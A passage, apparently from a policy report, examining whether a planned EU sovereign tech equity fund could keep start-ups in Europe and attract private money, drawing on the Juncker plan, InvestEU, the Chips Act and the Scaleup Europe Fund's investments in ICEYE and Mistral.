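| European unicorns, 2008 to 2021 | Nearly 30 per cent | European Investment Bank |

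Most companies stay, but the most valuable ones are much more likely to have left. In the Munich data, the 6 per cent of start-ups that moved account for 17 per cent of the total value, so the average company that moved is worth about three times as much as the average one that stayed.

Europe may be losing its best companies, but companies may also become more valuable because they move, since they gain access to American customers and investors. The timing of the moves gives some support to the second explanation. Domnick and colleagues found that companies often move in their first years, when hardly any of them can be worth $1 billion. Some of the unicorns that "left Europe" must therefore have left as small companies and grown large in America.

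If the fund makes investments above €300 million, those investments will come years after many founders have decided where to put their headquarters. The fund could influence that decision only if founders stayed in Europe because they expected to find large investors there later.

Most moves are also only partial. In the Joint Research Centre's data, 97 per cent of the companies that moved kept some operations in their home country, and only about three-quarters of the chief executives went abroad. Many founders do what investors call a flip. They create a new parent company, usually in Delaware, and make the European company its subsidiary, while the engineers stay where they are. The jobs remain in Europe, but legal control moves abroad, so the company would probably fail the Quantum Act's EU-control test.

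Michiel Scheffer, the president of the European Innovation Council, told Science|Business that there are "a lot of urban legends" about start-ups leaving. The rate at which they leave ranges from 1.9 per cent in Italy and Spain to 14.9 per cent in Romania. Deep-tech companies, which develop new technology from scientific research, move less often than companies in IT services or life sciences because they depend on expensive equipment. The fund is mainly for deep-tech companies, so the average rate may overstate the problem it is meant to address.

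Europe also loses companies to foreign takeovers, though the evidence on these is thinner. The European Investment Bank's 2024 study found that European scaleups often sell to foreign buyers. The best-known quantum case is from Britain, outside the EU, where the American company IonQ agreed in 2025 to buy Oxford Ionics for about $1.1 billion, almost entirely in its own shares. A high share price lets an American company buy a European rival with hardly any cash. A European investor could have funded Oxford Ionics to stay independent, but could not have offered its owners shares that the stock market valued so highly.

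### What founders say

The European Investment Bank's 2026 study is the most detailed source on why companies leave. Consultants from EY contacted 440 companies, interviewed founders or executives at 91, and used 71 of the interviews. Of these 71 companies, 55 had gone to the United States and 13 to Britain. Most were at an early stage.

Founders named access to markets and funding as their main reasons. The United States offers one large market with one main language, and its corporate customers are quicker to try new products. Founders also wanted simpler regulation and experienced sales staff. They described European engineers as skilled and relatively cheap, and all 71 companies kept part of their business in Europe.

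According to the study, investors' preference for American companies is the most important immediate trigger for companies to move. American funds often insist on investing in a Delaware company. In 11 cases, about 15 per cent, the company said investors had explicitly asked it to move. Other founders moved before anyone asked, because they expected the demand in a later funding round.

A European investor with enough money could remove that trigger, though not the attraction of American customers. The interviews cannot show how many founders would then have stayed. The researchers spoke only to companies that had left Europe or started abroad, and they warn that their sample is not representative. Companies that stayed may have faced the same lack of funding and the same 27 sets of rules, so without them as a comparison group, it is impossible to tell which obstacle distinguishes the companies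 that leave. Founders may also prefer to describe a move as something Europe forced on them.

The Joint Research Centre compared start-ups that had venture capital with similar ones that did not. Those with venture capital were about ten times as likely to move abroad, though only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of those without it moved. The Munich economists found that foreign venture capital, especially from the United States, strongly predicts a move. Both results fit the Commission's argument that foreign money pulls companies abroad, but they also fit the simpler explanation that American investors choose ambitious companies that already planned to sell in America.

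### Too few investors or too few strong companies

*Filling Europe’s late-stage funding void* (Mullin, 2026) blames the gap in late-stage funding on a shortage of patient investors in Europe. The size of European funds supports this. Quantonation's specialised quantum fund has €220 million and 55North's has €300 million, according to IT-Online. If each invests at most a tenth of its money in one company, they can invest no more than €22 million and €30 million respectively, which is too little to lead a round of several hundred million euros. Across all industries, European investors supply 78 per cent of the money in the earliest funding rounds but only half in scaleup rounds, according to the Jacques Delors Centre.

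Foreign investors supply the other half, however, so companies can have enough capital even if European investors provide too little. A company that raises €300 million from Californians has the money it needs. Europe may still lose control of it, but that is a concern about ownership, and addressing it would require a fund that replaces foreign money rather than adding to the total.

Other researchers put more weight on the companies themselves than on the supply of capital. The Joint Research Centre compared 16,004 venture-backed companies across five valuation groups and questioned whether venture capital alone can produce more unicorns, according to SwissCore's *Unicorns and lower-valued startups in Europe*. *Cross-regional venture capital flows in Europe* (Compano, Johanyak et al., 2026) studied investment between 267 European regions from 2008 to 2022. Regions with stronger networks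 of start-ups, universities and experienced founders attracted more venture capital, which is consistent with money following good companies. But distance still reduced investment, which suggests that some good companies in remote regions go without venture capital. Both explanations therefore have some support.

Prices could help show whether Europe is short of investors or of strong companies. If investors are scarce, companies have to give up more shares for each euro, and those who do invest should earn high returns. If strong companies are scarce, investors compete for them, and European companies cost as much as similar American ones. A new fund would lead to more factories and staff in the first case, but would mainly raise valuations in the second.

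The best evidence would come from comparing companies that narrowly won a large investment with companies that narrowly missed one. If the companies that missed out soon found the money elsewhere, or failed because nobody bought their product, capital was not the main obstacle. Europe has so few funding rounds above €100 million that researchers would need many years of data.

The European Investment Fund credits the European Tech Champions Initiative with almost doubling the number of mega-funds for growing European companies. If a lack of large funds was holding these companies back, European investors should lead many more large funding rounds over the next few years.

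A shortage of capital and a shortage of customers can also make each other worse. A company that cannot afford a sales team wins fewer customers, which makes it harder to attract investors.

### Mistral and the American AI companies

Mistral is the EU's best-funded developer of AI models. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion, the largest equity round ever for a European technology company, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity, an American firm, as co-leads. The other investors included ASML, BNP Paribas and the state of Luxembourg, as well as Nvidia and several American venture funds.

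Mistral, which has kept its headquarters in Paris, is an example of a European company that can raise very large sums, though with a foreign lead investor. If the Scaleup Europe Fund kept to its limit of €300 million, it supplied at most a tenth of the money raised.

American companies raise far more than European ones. In September 2025, when Mistral raised €1.7 billion, Anthropic raised $13 billion. In February 2026, Anthropic raised another $30 billion and OpenAI announced a $110 billion round, almost twice the target of the EU's planned fund.

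These companies also had far more customers. In February 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at about $14 billion a year and Mistral's at about $400 million. Anthropic's new valuation of $380 billion was about 27 times its annual sales, while Mistral's most recent valuation, from the previous September, was about 35 times. Investors therefore did not get Mistral's shares at the low price they could have demanded if it had been desperate for money.

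Mistral is only one company, and investors may have paid extra because it has so few European rivals. It might also have sold more if it had been able to buy more computing power earlier. Still, the price they paid suggests that the funding gap between Mistral and Anthropic has at least as much to do with sales as with a lack of willing investors.

### IQM, Pasqal and the stock market

The European Commission describes quantum start-ups as relying on foreign investors for their largest funding rounds, and the Finnish company IQM fits that description. The American firm Ten Eleven Ventures led its $320 million round in September 2025. The January 2025 round of France's Alice & Bob had French lead investors but was smaller, at €100 million.

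IQM and the French company Pasqal then listed on Nasdaq in summer 2026, each by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money on an exchange and then looks for a business to merge with. Neither moved its headquarters. IQM still had two-thirds of its 420 employees in Espoo, near Helsinki, according to *IQM lists on Nasdaq* (Dina, 2026). Before Pasqal's listing, *Pasqal's $2bn Nasdaq bet comes with a French veto* (Dina, 2026) reported that France kept the power to vet the company's buyers. So a company can raise American money without leaving Europe, at least for now.

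*France's Pasqal is public* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pasqal raised $360 million from its listing, although its filings had anticipated $500 million. Its shares closed at $19.11 on the first day, but few were traded. *Europe's deep tech SPACs trade 32% to 68% below $10* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 19 November the shares of Pasqal, IQM and the nuclear company Newcleo were trading between 32 and 68 per cent below their $10 listing price. Pasqal's shares had therefore fallen at least 64 per cent from their first-day close in less than three months.

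Investors had reasons for doubt. Pasqal's listing valued it at about $2 billion, or 100 times its 2025 sales of €16.5 million. IQM's prospectus warned that quantum computing might never succeed commercially on a large scale, according to Begeek's *IQM entre en Bourse, mais l'informatique quantique reste un pari géant* (2026). A fund could have financed these companies without a stock market listing, but it would have faced the same uncertainty about customer demand.

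The American company Quantinuum did much better than Pasqal. It listed in June at a value of $15.6 billion, about 500 times its 2025 sales, according to 金融界's *20亿美元押注中性原子* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. A shortage of European capital cannot explain the difference, because Pasqal was selling its shares on the American market too. Buyers probably thought Quantinuum had better technology or better prospects.

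IQM's 2025 round raised about €275 million, less than the Scaleup Europe Fund can now invest in one company by itself. Pasqal's listing raised only slightly more than that limit. European quantum companies may have lacked a large local investor in 2025, but they have one now. AI companies can use the larger investments that the Commission is planning for the new fund, but the most prominent one has had no trouble finding investors.

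In December 2026 IQM raised €82.5 million in its first share sale on the Helsinki exchange (Dina, 2026, *IQM raises €82.5M on Nasdaq Helsinki, with €55M from Ilmarinen*). Ilmarinen, a Finnish pension insurer, supplied two-thirds of the money. IQM had to sell the shares at a 10.1 per cent discount. It had €337 million after its American listing, so it was not short of cash, but its chief executive, Jan Goetz, said the new money would help it "move faster" towards error correction in 2027. The sale suggests that some European pension institutions will invest in a quantum company without a public fund investing alongside them, at least when the shares are listed and can be resold.

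## Whether public money would draw in enough private money

Ilmarinen invested €55 million in IQM without a public co-investor. The fund would need almost 800 times as much from private investors. The Commission hopes each public euro will attract up to six private euros. EU programmes have promised and reported such ratios since 2015. Many of the published figures are well above six, but they measure different things.

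### How the EU counts a multiple

In 2015 the Commission and the EIB Group launched the European Fund for Strategic Investments, better known as the Juncker plan after Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president. Most of its public money came as a guarantee. The EIB Group made loans and bought equity, and the EU promised to cover part of any losses from its budget.

*The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025), a report by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's independent spending watchdog, explains how the plan's multiple of fifteen was calculated. The guarantee and the EIB's own contribution, €33.5 billion in total, would allow the EIB Group to provide about €100 billion of financing, three times as much. Other investors would then bring the total to €500 billion, five times the EIB Group's financing.

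That figure of fifteen includes the whole cost of every project, including the EIB Group's loans and money from national governments. The six hoped for from the fund includes only private money, and probably compares it with all the public money. Converting one into the other requires only the private share of the total. If that share is s, each public euro comes with s ÷ (1 − s) private euros, so a ratio of six requires a private share of 86 per cent.

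At the end of 2022 the EIB Group reported a multiple of 16 for the Juncker plan. Private investors accounted for €363 billion of the €503 billion total, or 72 per cent. If the rest was public, each public euro was matched by only €2.6 of private money. A year later the private share was €332 billion out of €495 billion, and the same calculation gives €2.0.

A guarantee also supports more investment than the same amount of cash, because it costs the budget money only when investments fail. By the end of 2023, claims on the Juncker plan's guarantee had come to just €309 million. By contrast, the fund would need €500 million in cash to buy €500 million of shares.

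Multiples also grow with each layer of investors between the EU and the company. In one of the plan's equity products, the EIB Group added its own money to bring each euro of EU support to €2.33. It invested this in private funds alongside other investors, and those funds then bought shares in companies alongside still more investors. Counting all of this money, the EIB Group reported a multiple of almost 37. It reported about 9 for a guarantee on loans for students and training. Much of the difference comes from how the products work, so it is a poor guide to how many investors the public money persuaded to invest.

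### Investment that would have happened anyway

Additionality is the extent to which an investment would not have happened without public money, and a multiple does not measure it. The European Court of Auditors gives the example of a €15,000 project that would have been a €10,000 project without EU support. EU support added €5,000, but the Juncker plan's method counts the full €15,000.

The ratio of private to public money does not measure how much investment the fund adds. If the fund invests €100 million in an AI company and private investors put in €600 million, the ratio is six. But if those investors would have supplied the whole €700 million themselves, the fund has displaced €100 million of private money and added nothing. If the fund pays alone for a €100 million chip-testing plant that nobody else would finance, the ratio is zero, although the whole €100 million is additional investment.

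The fund's two aims would therefore conflict. A six-to-one ratio of private to public money is easiest to reach in companies that private investors already want, so a manager with that target has a reason to choose the companies that need the fund least.

### What the auditors found in the Juncker plan

The auditors concluded that the Juncker plan contributed substantially to closing the investment gap left by the financial crisis. But they estimated that the reported €503 billion of investment was €131 billion too high. Most of the excess, €77 billion, was investment that the EIB Group expected to follow from €7.8 billion that banks and funds had not yet passed on. Almost all of this money was for equity, which private funds invest over several years. Another €46 billion belonged to other EU programmes, and the rest came from cancelled projects and reporting dates.

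In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No. 07/2025* (2025), the national governments replied that most of the discrepancy came from a difference in method. The Commission counts investment once contracts are signed, while the auditors wait until the money reaches companies. This defence is fair if the money arrives. About €53 billion of the overstatement would still remain, although the Commission says it is hard to separate EU programmes that support the same loans. The fund could cause the same confusion if officials announce €50 billion on the day investors sign, years before companies receive most of it.

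The evidence that the plan led to investment that would not have happened otherwise was weaker. Of the 12 managers of equity products the auditors questioned, nine said the plan let them invest more and 11 said the European Investment Fund's participation attracted other investors, but all 12 had benefited from the plan. The EIB's method paper says the plan's effect is "difficult to demonstrate and cannot be conclusively proven". An evaluation in 2018 found that some projects in the sectors the plan supported could raise money on the market. The Commission considered a statistical comparison with what would have happened without the plan but never carried it out, arguing that it lacked timely data.

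### InvestEU, the successor

InvestEU took over from the Juncker plan in 2021 and also relies on guarantees. The European Commission (2024) expected the programme, as it stood at the end of 2023, to mobilise €218 billion, or 14.76 times the guarantee, with 65 per cent of it coming from private sources. That is more than nine private euros per euro of guarantee, but only 1.8 per euro of all public money. Both ratios are correct, and officials reporting on the new fund could face a similar choice about which to use.

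Later totals are higher. The European Investment Bank expected €342 billion from the operations its group had approved by mid-2025. By June 2026 the programme had mobilised €400 billion, according to European Business Magazine's *EU and EIB Add €22 Billion to InvestEU*. The Brussels Times' *InvestEU expansion promises €70bn boost, aims to transform SMEs, green tech* (2026) reported that the EIB's president, Nadia Calviño, still put the multiple at €15 of investment per euro of guarantee.

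These totals probably still include investment that has not happened yet. Counter Balance, a campaign group that monitors public banks, made this objection in *Industry Support at All Costs* when the Commission was claiming nearly €300 billion. InvestEU is at least more open than the Juncker plan was, because the Commission discloses how much of the money in signed agreements has not yet reached recipients.

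The European Commission also credits InvestEU with high additionality, based partly on economic simulations whose results depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the programme. After the Juncker audit, the Commission said it was willing to consider surveys and interviews to check additionality in future programmes. But asking recipients whether they needed the money would repeat the main weakness of the earlier evidence.

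### Targets that depend on other people's money

The EU's 2018 plan for artificial intelligence aimed for €20 billion of public and private investment in total from 2018 to 2020, then €20 billion a year over the following decade. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) found that the EU had exceeded the first target. Gupta counts the plan as a failure because the EU invested at most €9 billion in 2019, but this compares 2019 with the yearly target, which applied only later.

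The plan may have contributed little to this. The Commission had not documented why it chose the target or specified how to measure it. Private partners contributed about as much to the Commission's AI research projects as to its other ones. Over the same three years, the gap between AI investment in the EU and the United States more than doubled.

Two equity schemes in the plan resemble the fund more closely. One was a pilot, begun in 2020, with a €100 million guarantee that the EU expected to lead to €1.3 billion of investment over ten years. It had paid out €394 million by the end of 2022, a respectable pace. But 12 of the 20 companies that the auditors sampled could not show that they were developing breakthrough AI, and about half the recipients were outside the EU. The other, the European Innovation Council Fund, chose companies more strictly, but by the end of 2022 it had invested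 only 2 per cent of its budget for 2021 and 2022, partly because the Commission was restructuring it.

The Chips Act of 2022 assumed a lower ratio of private to public money. It announced at least €43 billion of investment by 2030, nearly all of it public, and expected about the same amount from private investors. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion of the €86 billion total. It had no mandate to coordinate national governments' spending, and it tracked new factories partly through press releases. The Commission listed 13 plants of a kind new to Europe, with €26 billion of state aid and €60 billion of private money, but had approved only four of them.

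Companies can also change their plans after a government has promised its share. Germany offered Intel almost €9.9 billion towards a chip factory in Magdeburg that would have cost about €30 billion. Intel abandoned the project in July 2025.

The Commission forecasts that the EU will have 11.7 per cent of the world chip market in 2030, against a target of 20 per cent. This shortfall is weak evidence about whether public money draws in private money, because meeting the target would have required Europe to roughly quadruple its capacity while its rivals were also expanding. The Chips Act's financing is more relevant to the fund, because when a total depends on national governments and a few large companies, one cancelled project can remove a large part of it.

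### What public bodies bought themselves

The EuroHPC supercomputers are Gupta's main example of the EU succeeding when it buys something itself. JUPITER, which opened in Jülich, Germany, in 2025, cost about €500 million. EuroHPC paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest. JUPITER later became the first computer in Europe to reach a billion billion calculations per second.

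JUPITER's financing was simple because the public partners wanted a particular machine and could pay for all of it. But buying a supercomputer is easier than building up companies that can make one, and JUPITER's main processors come from Nvidia.

Batteries, Gupta's other success, did attract private money. Europe's production capacity grew two hundredfold, mostly through Asian manufacturers. A similar result in AI or quantum computing would bring factories and jobs but not the European ownership that the Commission wants.

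### What investors have promised so far

The European Tech Champions Initiative is a better guide than the guarantee programmes, because it uses cash to support equity investment. The EIB Group and six member states supplied the €3.9 billion in its first round, and private investors put money only into the funds it supported. The European Investment Fund puts the total at €20 billion, or about four outside euros for each euro from the initiative, though some of the outside money may also be public. By the end of February 2026, three years after the initiative started, about €2.8 billion had reached 40 EU companies.

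The second round invites private investors into the initiative itself. The EIB Group approved it in March 2026 and planned for investors to "indicate earmarked commitments" on a new platform, according to the European Investment Fund (EIF)'s *EIB Group powers up flagship investment instruments to boost Europe's tech leadership* (2026). In July, governments from all 27 member states backed the launch, and the EIF named seven private investors, including Danske Bank, Santander and the Italian asset manager Azimut. The actual size would depend on the first closing, due in the second half of the year.

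On 9 November, seven governments pledged about €2 billion, and institutions pledged more than €8 billion in statements of intent. The EIB Group's maximum of €1.25 billion would bring the public money to about €3.25 billion. If the institutions put exactly €8 billion into the initiative, they would contribute about €2.50 for each euro of public money, and the total would still be almost €4 billion short of the €15 billion the initiative aims to raise over its lifetime. The actual ratio could be lower, since the institutions may put some of the money into other funds.

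Many of these promises follow from the European Institutional Investors Pact, a voluntary framework for pension funds, banks and insurers that the Commission and the EIB Group launched in September 2026. The Commission runs a forum where these investors can discuss regulation and investment policy, and the EIB Group runs a platform that shows them European funds they could invest in and ways to sell their stakes later. Thirteen institutions had indicated that they would help finance European companies, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026).

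The €20 billion in that headline, which includes public money, matches the combined targets of the European Tech Champions Initiative's second round and the Scaleup Europe Fund, so it should not be added to them. The Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would need more than twice as much from private investors alone, and many of the likely investors have already been asked to finance the other two.

The Scaleup Europe Fund's plan implies four euros from other investors for each euro from the Commission, but in late September The Brussels Times still described the fund's €5 billion as a target. Neither the Commission nor EQT appears to have published how much private investors have formally committed. That figure would be the best early test of the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund's ratio, because both funds would offer similar investments to similar institutions.

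### Studies of crowding in and crowding out

James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann concluded in *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015) that government venture capital mostly adds to private investment rather than replacing it. They studied companies in 25 countries that received venture capital between 2000 and 2008. Companies with both government-backed and private investors raised more than companies with only private investors, and much more than companies with only government-backed investors. Countries and industries with more government venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more venture capital per company.

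This is encouraging for a fund that would invest alongside private investors, but governments may put money into places and companies that were already attracting investors. Massimiliano Guerini and Anita Quas partly addressed this problem in *Governmental Venture Capital in Europe* (2016) by following individual European technology companies. They found that government venture capital made a company more likely to receive private venture capital later, even after allowing for differences between companies.

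Canada is the main counterexample. From the 1980s, governments there gave tax credits to individuals who invested in venture funds sponsored by labour unions. In *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006), Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh found that these funds displaced so much other investment that they may have reduced Canada's total supply of venture capital. The tax credits let the funds accept lower returns and outbid private investors. Critics fear the EU fund would also outbid private investors.

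The most convincing numbers come from research grants, because researchers can compare applicants that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. Sabrina Howell did this in *Financing Innovation* (2017) for small companies that applied to the US Department of Energy. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent. A second, larger grant had no such effect. Young companies used the first grant to build a prototype, which showed investors whether the technology worked. The fund would invest much later, when investors can already see the product and the first customers, so they would probably learn less from its involvement.

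Newer research also shows that more private money does not always create companies or help them grow. *Investor Tax Credits and Entrepreneurship* (Matthew Denes, Howell and colleagues, 2023) examined 31 American states' tax credits for people who invest in start-ups. The credits increased these investments by about 18 per cent but had no significant effect on the creation or growth of companies. Much of the benefit went to investors who would probably have supported the same companies anyway.

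Public money can also deter private partners. In an experiment in China for *Investing with the Government*, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu (2024) showed private fund managers profiles of possible investors with randomly varied characteristics, and promised to use the managers' answers to arrange real introductions. On average, managers preferred investors without government ties, mainly because they feared political interference, and the most successful managers disliked such ties most. EU institutions have much less power over companies than the Chinese state, but the best European companies have other offers and may refuse the fund's money if it comes with political conditions.

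These studies suggest that public money can add to private investment when private investors share the decisions and the risk. None tested a fund that makes €500 million investments, and none supports a particular ratio such as six.

### A fund at one, three or six to one

The table compares the EU's record with the ratio hoped for from the fund. It counts all public money, including the EIB Group's.

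| Programme | Basis of the figure | Private euros per public euro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips Act, whole package | Announced plan | 1.0 |
| InvestEU | Expected, end of 2023 | 1.8 |
| Juncker plan | Reported, end of 2022 and 2023 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Chips Act, 13 new plants | Expected, mostly not yet approved | 2.3 |
| European Tech Champions Initiative, second round | Statements of intent, November 2026 | At most about 2.5 |
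| Scaleup Europe Fund | Target, if all other investors are private | 4.0 |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | One official's hope | 6.0 |

Most of the figures are between about two and three, and even these are partly based on estimates or promises. The Juncker plan and InvestEU also financed many infrastructure projects and loans, which attract different investors than an equity fund does. But the second round of the European Tech Champions Initiative, which is all equity, has not done noticeably better so far. Three to one is therefore a fairly optimistic assumption for the fund, and six to one would be exceptional.

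If the public share stays at about €7.1 billion, the ratio decides how large the fund can be:

| Private euros per public euro | Size of the fund | Public money needed to reach €50 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €14.3 billion | €25 billion |
| 3 | €28.6 billion | €12.5 billion |
| 6 | €50 billion | €7.1 billion |

If the fund drew in two euros of private money for each public euro, it would raise €21.4 billion. At three to one, it would have enough for about 34 investments of €500 million, instead of 60, after the allowance for fees and reserves used earlier.

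The official's ratio of six private euros to each public euro would be easier to reach if it applied only to money from the EU budget. In the earlier illustration, the EU budget supplied €4.5 billion of the €7.1 billion in public money. Six times that €4.5 billion would be €27 billion in private money, bringing the fund to about €34 billion. The fund would then have 3.8 private euros for each euro of public money from all sources.

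It would be easier still if officials counted investors who buy shares alongside the fund. By that measure, the Scaleup Europe Fund probably reached a ratio of at least nine in Mistral's latest round. But the other investors wanted shares in Mistral and did not have to trust the Scaleup Europe Fund's manager with their money for a decade or more. Investors in the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund would have to trust its manager for that long, before knowing which companies it will invest in.

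Even a ratio of three private euros to each public euro would overstate the fund's effect on European companies if some of the private money would have reached them anyway. At that ratio, private investors would supply €21.4 billion. If half of that would have gone into the same companies without the fund, the public money would draw in €10.7 billion, or €1.50 for each public euro.

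## Whether governments make good shareholders in technology companies

Even if the fund raises its €50 billion, it could lose much of it. Its manager would have to choose perhaps 30 to 60 companies, decide which to support again when they run short of cash, and eventually sell the shares. A private fund does this to make a profit. A public fund is also meant to keep factories and head offices in Europe, and these goals sometimes conflict.

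### Vetoes, losses and sales

Suppose the fund has put €500 million into a chip company that will close unless it gets another €300 million. The first €500 million is spent, so a commercial investor would consider only whether the new €300 million will earn a return. A minister who expects 2,000 job losses just before an election has other reasons to invest. The partners could guard against this by allowing a second investment only if a new private investor joins and negotiates the price. That would stop most rescues of bad companies, but in a slump it would also deny money to some good ones.

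The partners also have to decide who can reject an investment. If each government had a veto, one could block an investment in a Dutch company, for example, until the fund backed a company from its own country. But without any public veto, the manager could spend public money on companies that didn't need it. Public investors commonly compromise by writing guidelines in advance and letting the manager decide within them.

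A state can plan the sale of its shares more easily when it mainly wants to start a private market. Israel's Yozma programme, launched in 1993 with $100 million, took minority stakes in ten venture funds and gave their private investors five years to buy out the state at cost plus interest. Investors in eight of the ten did. The state gave up most of its profit but never had to judge when to sell. The EU fund could not copy this easily, because the EU wants a say in who owns the companies afterwards.

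### The European Innovation Council Fund's lost year

The European Innovation Council Fund was supposed to start buying shares on a large scale in 2021, after a three-year pilot. Early that year the Innovation Council realised that it could not manage stakes in hundreds of companies itself, according to Science|Business' *EU start-ups in limbo as Commission dithers* (2022). The Commission wanted to hand the job to the European Investment Bank, but the member states did not agree until February 2022. Even then, the Commission's budget department reportedly still worried about the risk of putting EU money directly into companies.

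In October 2021 the Council told the winning companies that their grants would start arriving within two to four months. In May 2022 those due both a grant and equity still had no date for either. One French company with about 20 employees had already begun its project and was considering stopping it and letting staff go.

A Commission spokesman blamed the European Innovation Council fund's delays on the move to a new legal basis, according to Science|Business' *European Innovation Council fund is yet to start giving out money* (2022). The European Parliament's draft report called the delays "completely and only" the result of conflicts between Commission departments, according to Science|Business' *Parliament and Commission lock horns over European Innovation Council delays*. The European Innovation Council's own board also blamed the Commission, and Research Professional News' *Board calls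 for assessment of all options for ownership* put the delay at about a year. The fund made its first equity decisions under the new programme in November 2022, totalling €190 million for 35 companies, according to Agence Europe's *EIC Fund to invest €190 million in equity investments*.

Parliament's remedy was more political control. In a resolution passed by 592 votes to 19, summarised in the European Parliament's *Implementation report on the European Innovation Council*, it asked for the Commission to have full control of both grants and equity and to be able to step in at any stage of an investment. It also wanted the fund to be free to invest alone or lead a round. The Commission had already moved the other way. An outside manager has taken the investment decisions since autumn 2022, and the European Investment Bank has temporarily held the Commission's shares since January 2024, according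 to the European Innovation Council's *EIC Investments*. The disagreement could return, because Parliament has to approve the Quantum Act and can amend its clauses on the new fund. But voters have elected a new Parliament since the resolution, and its members may take a different view.

The European Innovation Council Fund has since invested over €1.7 billion and has nearly 350 companies in its portfolio, Mullin reports. Three of them reached unicorn valuations in 2025. The fund also counts 12 exits, but this is a poor measure of profit because an exit is any sale of its stake, including one at a loss. The *EIC Impact Report 2026* (2026), published by EISMEA, the agency that runs the Council's programmes, reports that only 1 per cent of companies moved away. That is lower than the Joint Research Centre's rate for start-ups with venture capital, but many of the Council's companies received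 their money recently and have had less time to leave.

### What the Commission handed to EQT

The Commission gave up more control in the Scaleup Europe Fund than in the European Innovation Council's main programme for start-ups. In the start-up programme, public evaluators choose the companies, and then the outside manager and the European Investment Bank check their finances. In the Scaleup Europe Fund, EQT, the outside manager, also chooses the companies. The Commission and the other investors have seats in the fund's governance bodies but do not direct individual deals, according to the European Innovation Council.

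EQT will invest some of its own money in the fund, so it will share any losses. When it was appointed, it promised a "significant commitment" but gave no amount. EQT (2026) also said that the fund would back companies from their second major funding round onward. This arrangement has its own conflict of interest, because EQT runs other venture and growth funds. If the Scaleup Europe Fund bought into companies those funds already own, it could raise the value of EQT's stakes. An independent committee, or an outside investor who sets the price, would need to approve such deals.

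Large institutions have accepted the terms. The Dutch pension fund ABP is putting €250 million into the Scaleup Europe Fund, according to *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund* (Didymus, 2026). Danish state-owned EIFO is putting in another €200 million (Didymus, 2026, *EIFO anchors EQT-managed European scaleup fund with €200m commitment*), so some of the money from outside the Commission is public.

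The Commission completed the legal steps on 4 August 2026, according to its *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). EQT announced the first investment the next day, though Stanciuc dates it to autumn, when the Commission had expected it. The process took about 15 months from the first plans to the first investment. With one manager making the decisions, the Scaleup Europe Fund avoided the kind of dispute that had held up the European Innovation Council Fund.

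### ICEYE, the first investment

ICEYE operates radar satellites that can observe the ground at night and through clouds, and it has sold complete satellite systems to seven European governments. The Scaleup Europe Fund joined a €1 billion funding round that valued the company at more than €10 billion. Only €450 million of the round was new capital for ICEYE, according to EQT (2026). The rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares.

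Paperjam's *The European Scale-up Fund selects Iceye as its first investment* (2026) reported that EQT had not disclosed the size of the fund's stake. Staunstrup (2026), in *EQT:s nya jättefond gör debut, satsar på finskt spionsatellitbolag*, puts it at €300 million, split between new and existing shares. If the fund bought them in the same proportion as the whole round, about €135 million reached ICEYE and €165 million went to earlier investors. Buying existing shares gives the company no money to build satellites, but it can be useful because early investors who get their money back can finance other start-ups and have less reason to push for a sale of the company.

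Bloomberg's *Space Startup Iceye Raises Funding at $2.8 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that when ICEYE raised €200 million in December 2025, its chief executive said the company was profitable and the funding was "not strictly necessary". ICEYE announced the €1 billion round on 9 June 2026, almost two months before the Scaleup Europe Fund legally existed. Bloomberg's *Satellite Startup Iceye Valuation Tops €10 Billion on New Funds* (2026) listed the American firm General Atlantic as the round's leader and Nokia, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and two Finnish state-owned investors as participants. Tech.eu's *Scaleup Europe Fund makes first investment, co-leading Iceye's €1BN round* (2026) later named the EU's fund as co-leader. EQT may have agreed to invest before June, so the dates do not prove that others would have supplied the whole sum, but a profitable company with these backers is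 still a weak example of additionality.

The €300 million investment in ICEYE is easier to defend as a commercial choice. The company reported unaudited sales of more than €250 million for 2025, operating earnings of over €100 million before depreciation, and orders worth more than €1.5 billion. The main doubt is the price. In December, when ICEYE was valued at €2.4 billion, €300 million would have bought 12.5 per cent of the company, but six months later it bought less than 3 per cent.

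### The Jacques Delors Centre's conditions

In April 2026, before EQT's appointment, the Jacques Delors Centre set out conditions under which the Scaleup Europe Fund would do something private funds do not. The table compares these conditions with the ICEYE deal.

| Condition | Reason | ICEYE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invest in rounds of €100–500 million | Few European funds can | €450 million of new capital in a €1 billion deal |
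| Choose companies with fewer than 500 employees | Reach innovative companies with few assets | More than 1,000 employees |
| Choose risky, expensive technology of strategic importance | Private investors neglect technology that mostly benefits others | Strategic and expensive, but already profitable |
| Lead or co-lead rounds | Select European co-investors and get a seat on the board | Co-led with an American firm |
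| Require companies to be in the EU or moving there | Keep the technology in Europe | Headquarters in Finland |

ICEYE clearly meets the last condition but fails the one on size, a limit of 500 employees, and its profits make it less risky than the companies the Centre had in mind. That limit may be too strict for investments this large, since a company that can use €300 million often already has more employees than that. One deal is too few to judge EQT by, but Mistral, which the fund backed a month later, also had plenty of other willing investors. So far, the fund's best-known choices look like those of a good private growth fund.

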